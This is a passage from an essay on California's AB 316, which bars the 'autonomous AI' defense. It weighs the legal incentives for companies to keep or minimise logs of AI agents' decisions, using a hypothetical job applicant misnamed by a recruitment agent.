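California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". In *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*, the law firm Baker Botts compares this defense to a failed argument by Air Canada, which told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity after the chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares.

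AB 316 doesn't make companies liable for everything their agents do. Nowak would still have to prove her case, and the company could still argue about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and how much of it was somebody else's fault. (The law would govern her claims under California law, but probably not the federal ones.)

Records matter more once a company can no longer argue that "the agent did it by itself", because each of its remaining arguments needs evidence. The company needs the score sheet and test runs to show that the misspelling made no difference. It needs its earlier tests and error reports to show that it couldn't have foreseen the problem, and the request with "Nowak" and the receipt with "Novak" to recover money from the verification firm. Baker Botts recommends keeping test results, monitoring logs, evidence of human oversight and audit trails for model updates.

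However, a monitoring report from January 2028 that mentions frequent mismatches in Polish names would defeat the argument about foreseeability.

### The incentive to log less

A cautious lawyer might conclude that the company should record as little as possible. The court could order OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations only because OpenAI had them. The recruitment agent's log shows that R-12 spent 24 seconds on Nowak's case, and without that entry R-12 could testify that the review was careful. Lawyers also have to read the records the company keeps, which is expensive. Rule 37(e) adds to the incentive to record less, because it lets courts penalize a company for losing a record but not for never creating one.

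*AI compliance* (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026), a podcast on the financial industry, describes clients that are sure they must capture chatbots' messages to customers but are much less sure about agents that work internally. Many accept the risk of not archiving the internal material, while others leave it in Microsoft's system for longer in case a regulator asks for it. Robert Cruz of Smarsh, which sells archiving software, warns that a decision not to capture AI use can push employees towards unapproved tools. That is a better argument against banning tools than against leaving them unrecorded, since employees rarely mind if nobody records their use.

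Two stronger replies apply to the recruitment agent. California already requires the company to keep the data, and from December 2027 the EU will require the system to log relevant events. The company also can't control all the evidence. Nowak may obtain the search for "Novak" from the verification firm and the rejection from her own inbox, while the company has no record that it sent the right name.

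An employer also has to explain its decisions. If Nowak alleged intentional discrimination and had some initial evidence, the company would have to give a legitimate reason for rejecting her. If she proved that the screening disproportionately excluded Polish applicants, the company would have to show that the screening was job-related and consistent with business necessity. Without the score sheet, it would have to rely on R-12's memory of one case among perhaps a thousand that day. A company that doesn't record the names also can't discover the fault, and may repeat it until the claim involves hundreds of applicants.

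These replies are less convincing where no rule requires a record, nobody else has one and the people affected are unlikely to notice. One example is an agent that decides which small suppliers get a reply to their emails. Its operator may well save money by logging less, and only a legal duty or a customer or insurer that insists on records is likely to change that.

Legislators could instead reduce the legal risk of keeping logs, as they did for cockpit recordings by limiting their use. Similar limits on the raw log would deprive Nowak of her best evidence. Protecting what a company does after a failure makes more sense. Federal evidence rules already bar a party from using a later repair to prove fault, so the company can start comparing names automatically without admitting that it should have done so before. Some companies have asked for a similar privilege for candid internal reviews,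 but courts have mostly refused.

A company can still delete records that have no bearing on a decision, such as retry counts, without hiding anything, if it sets the deletion schedule before any dispute. Deleting the name used in a licence search wouldn't be reasonable, because that name can affect the decision.
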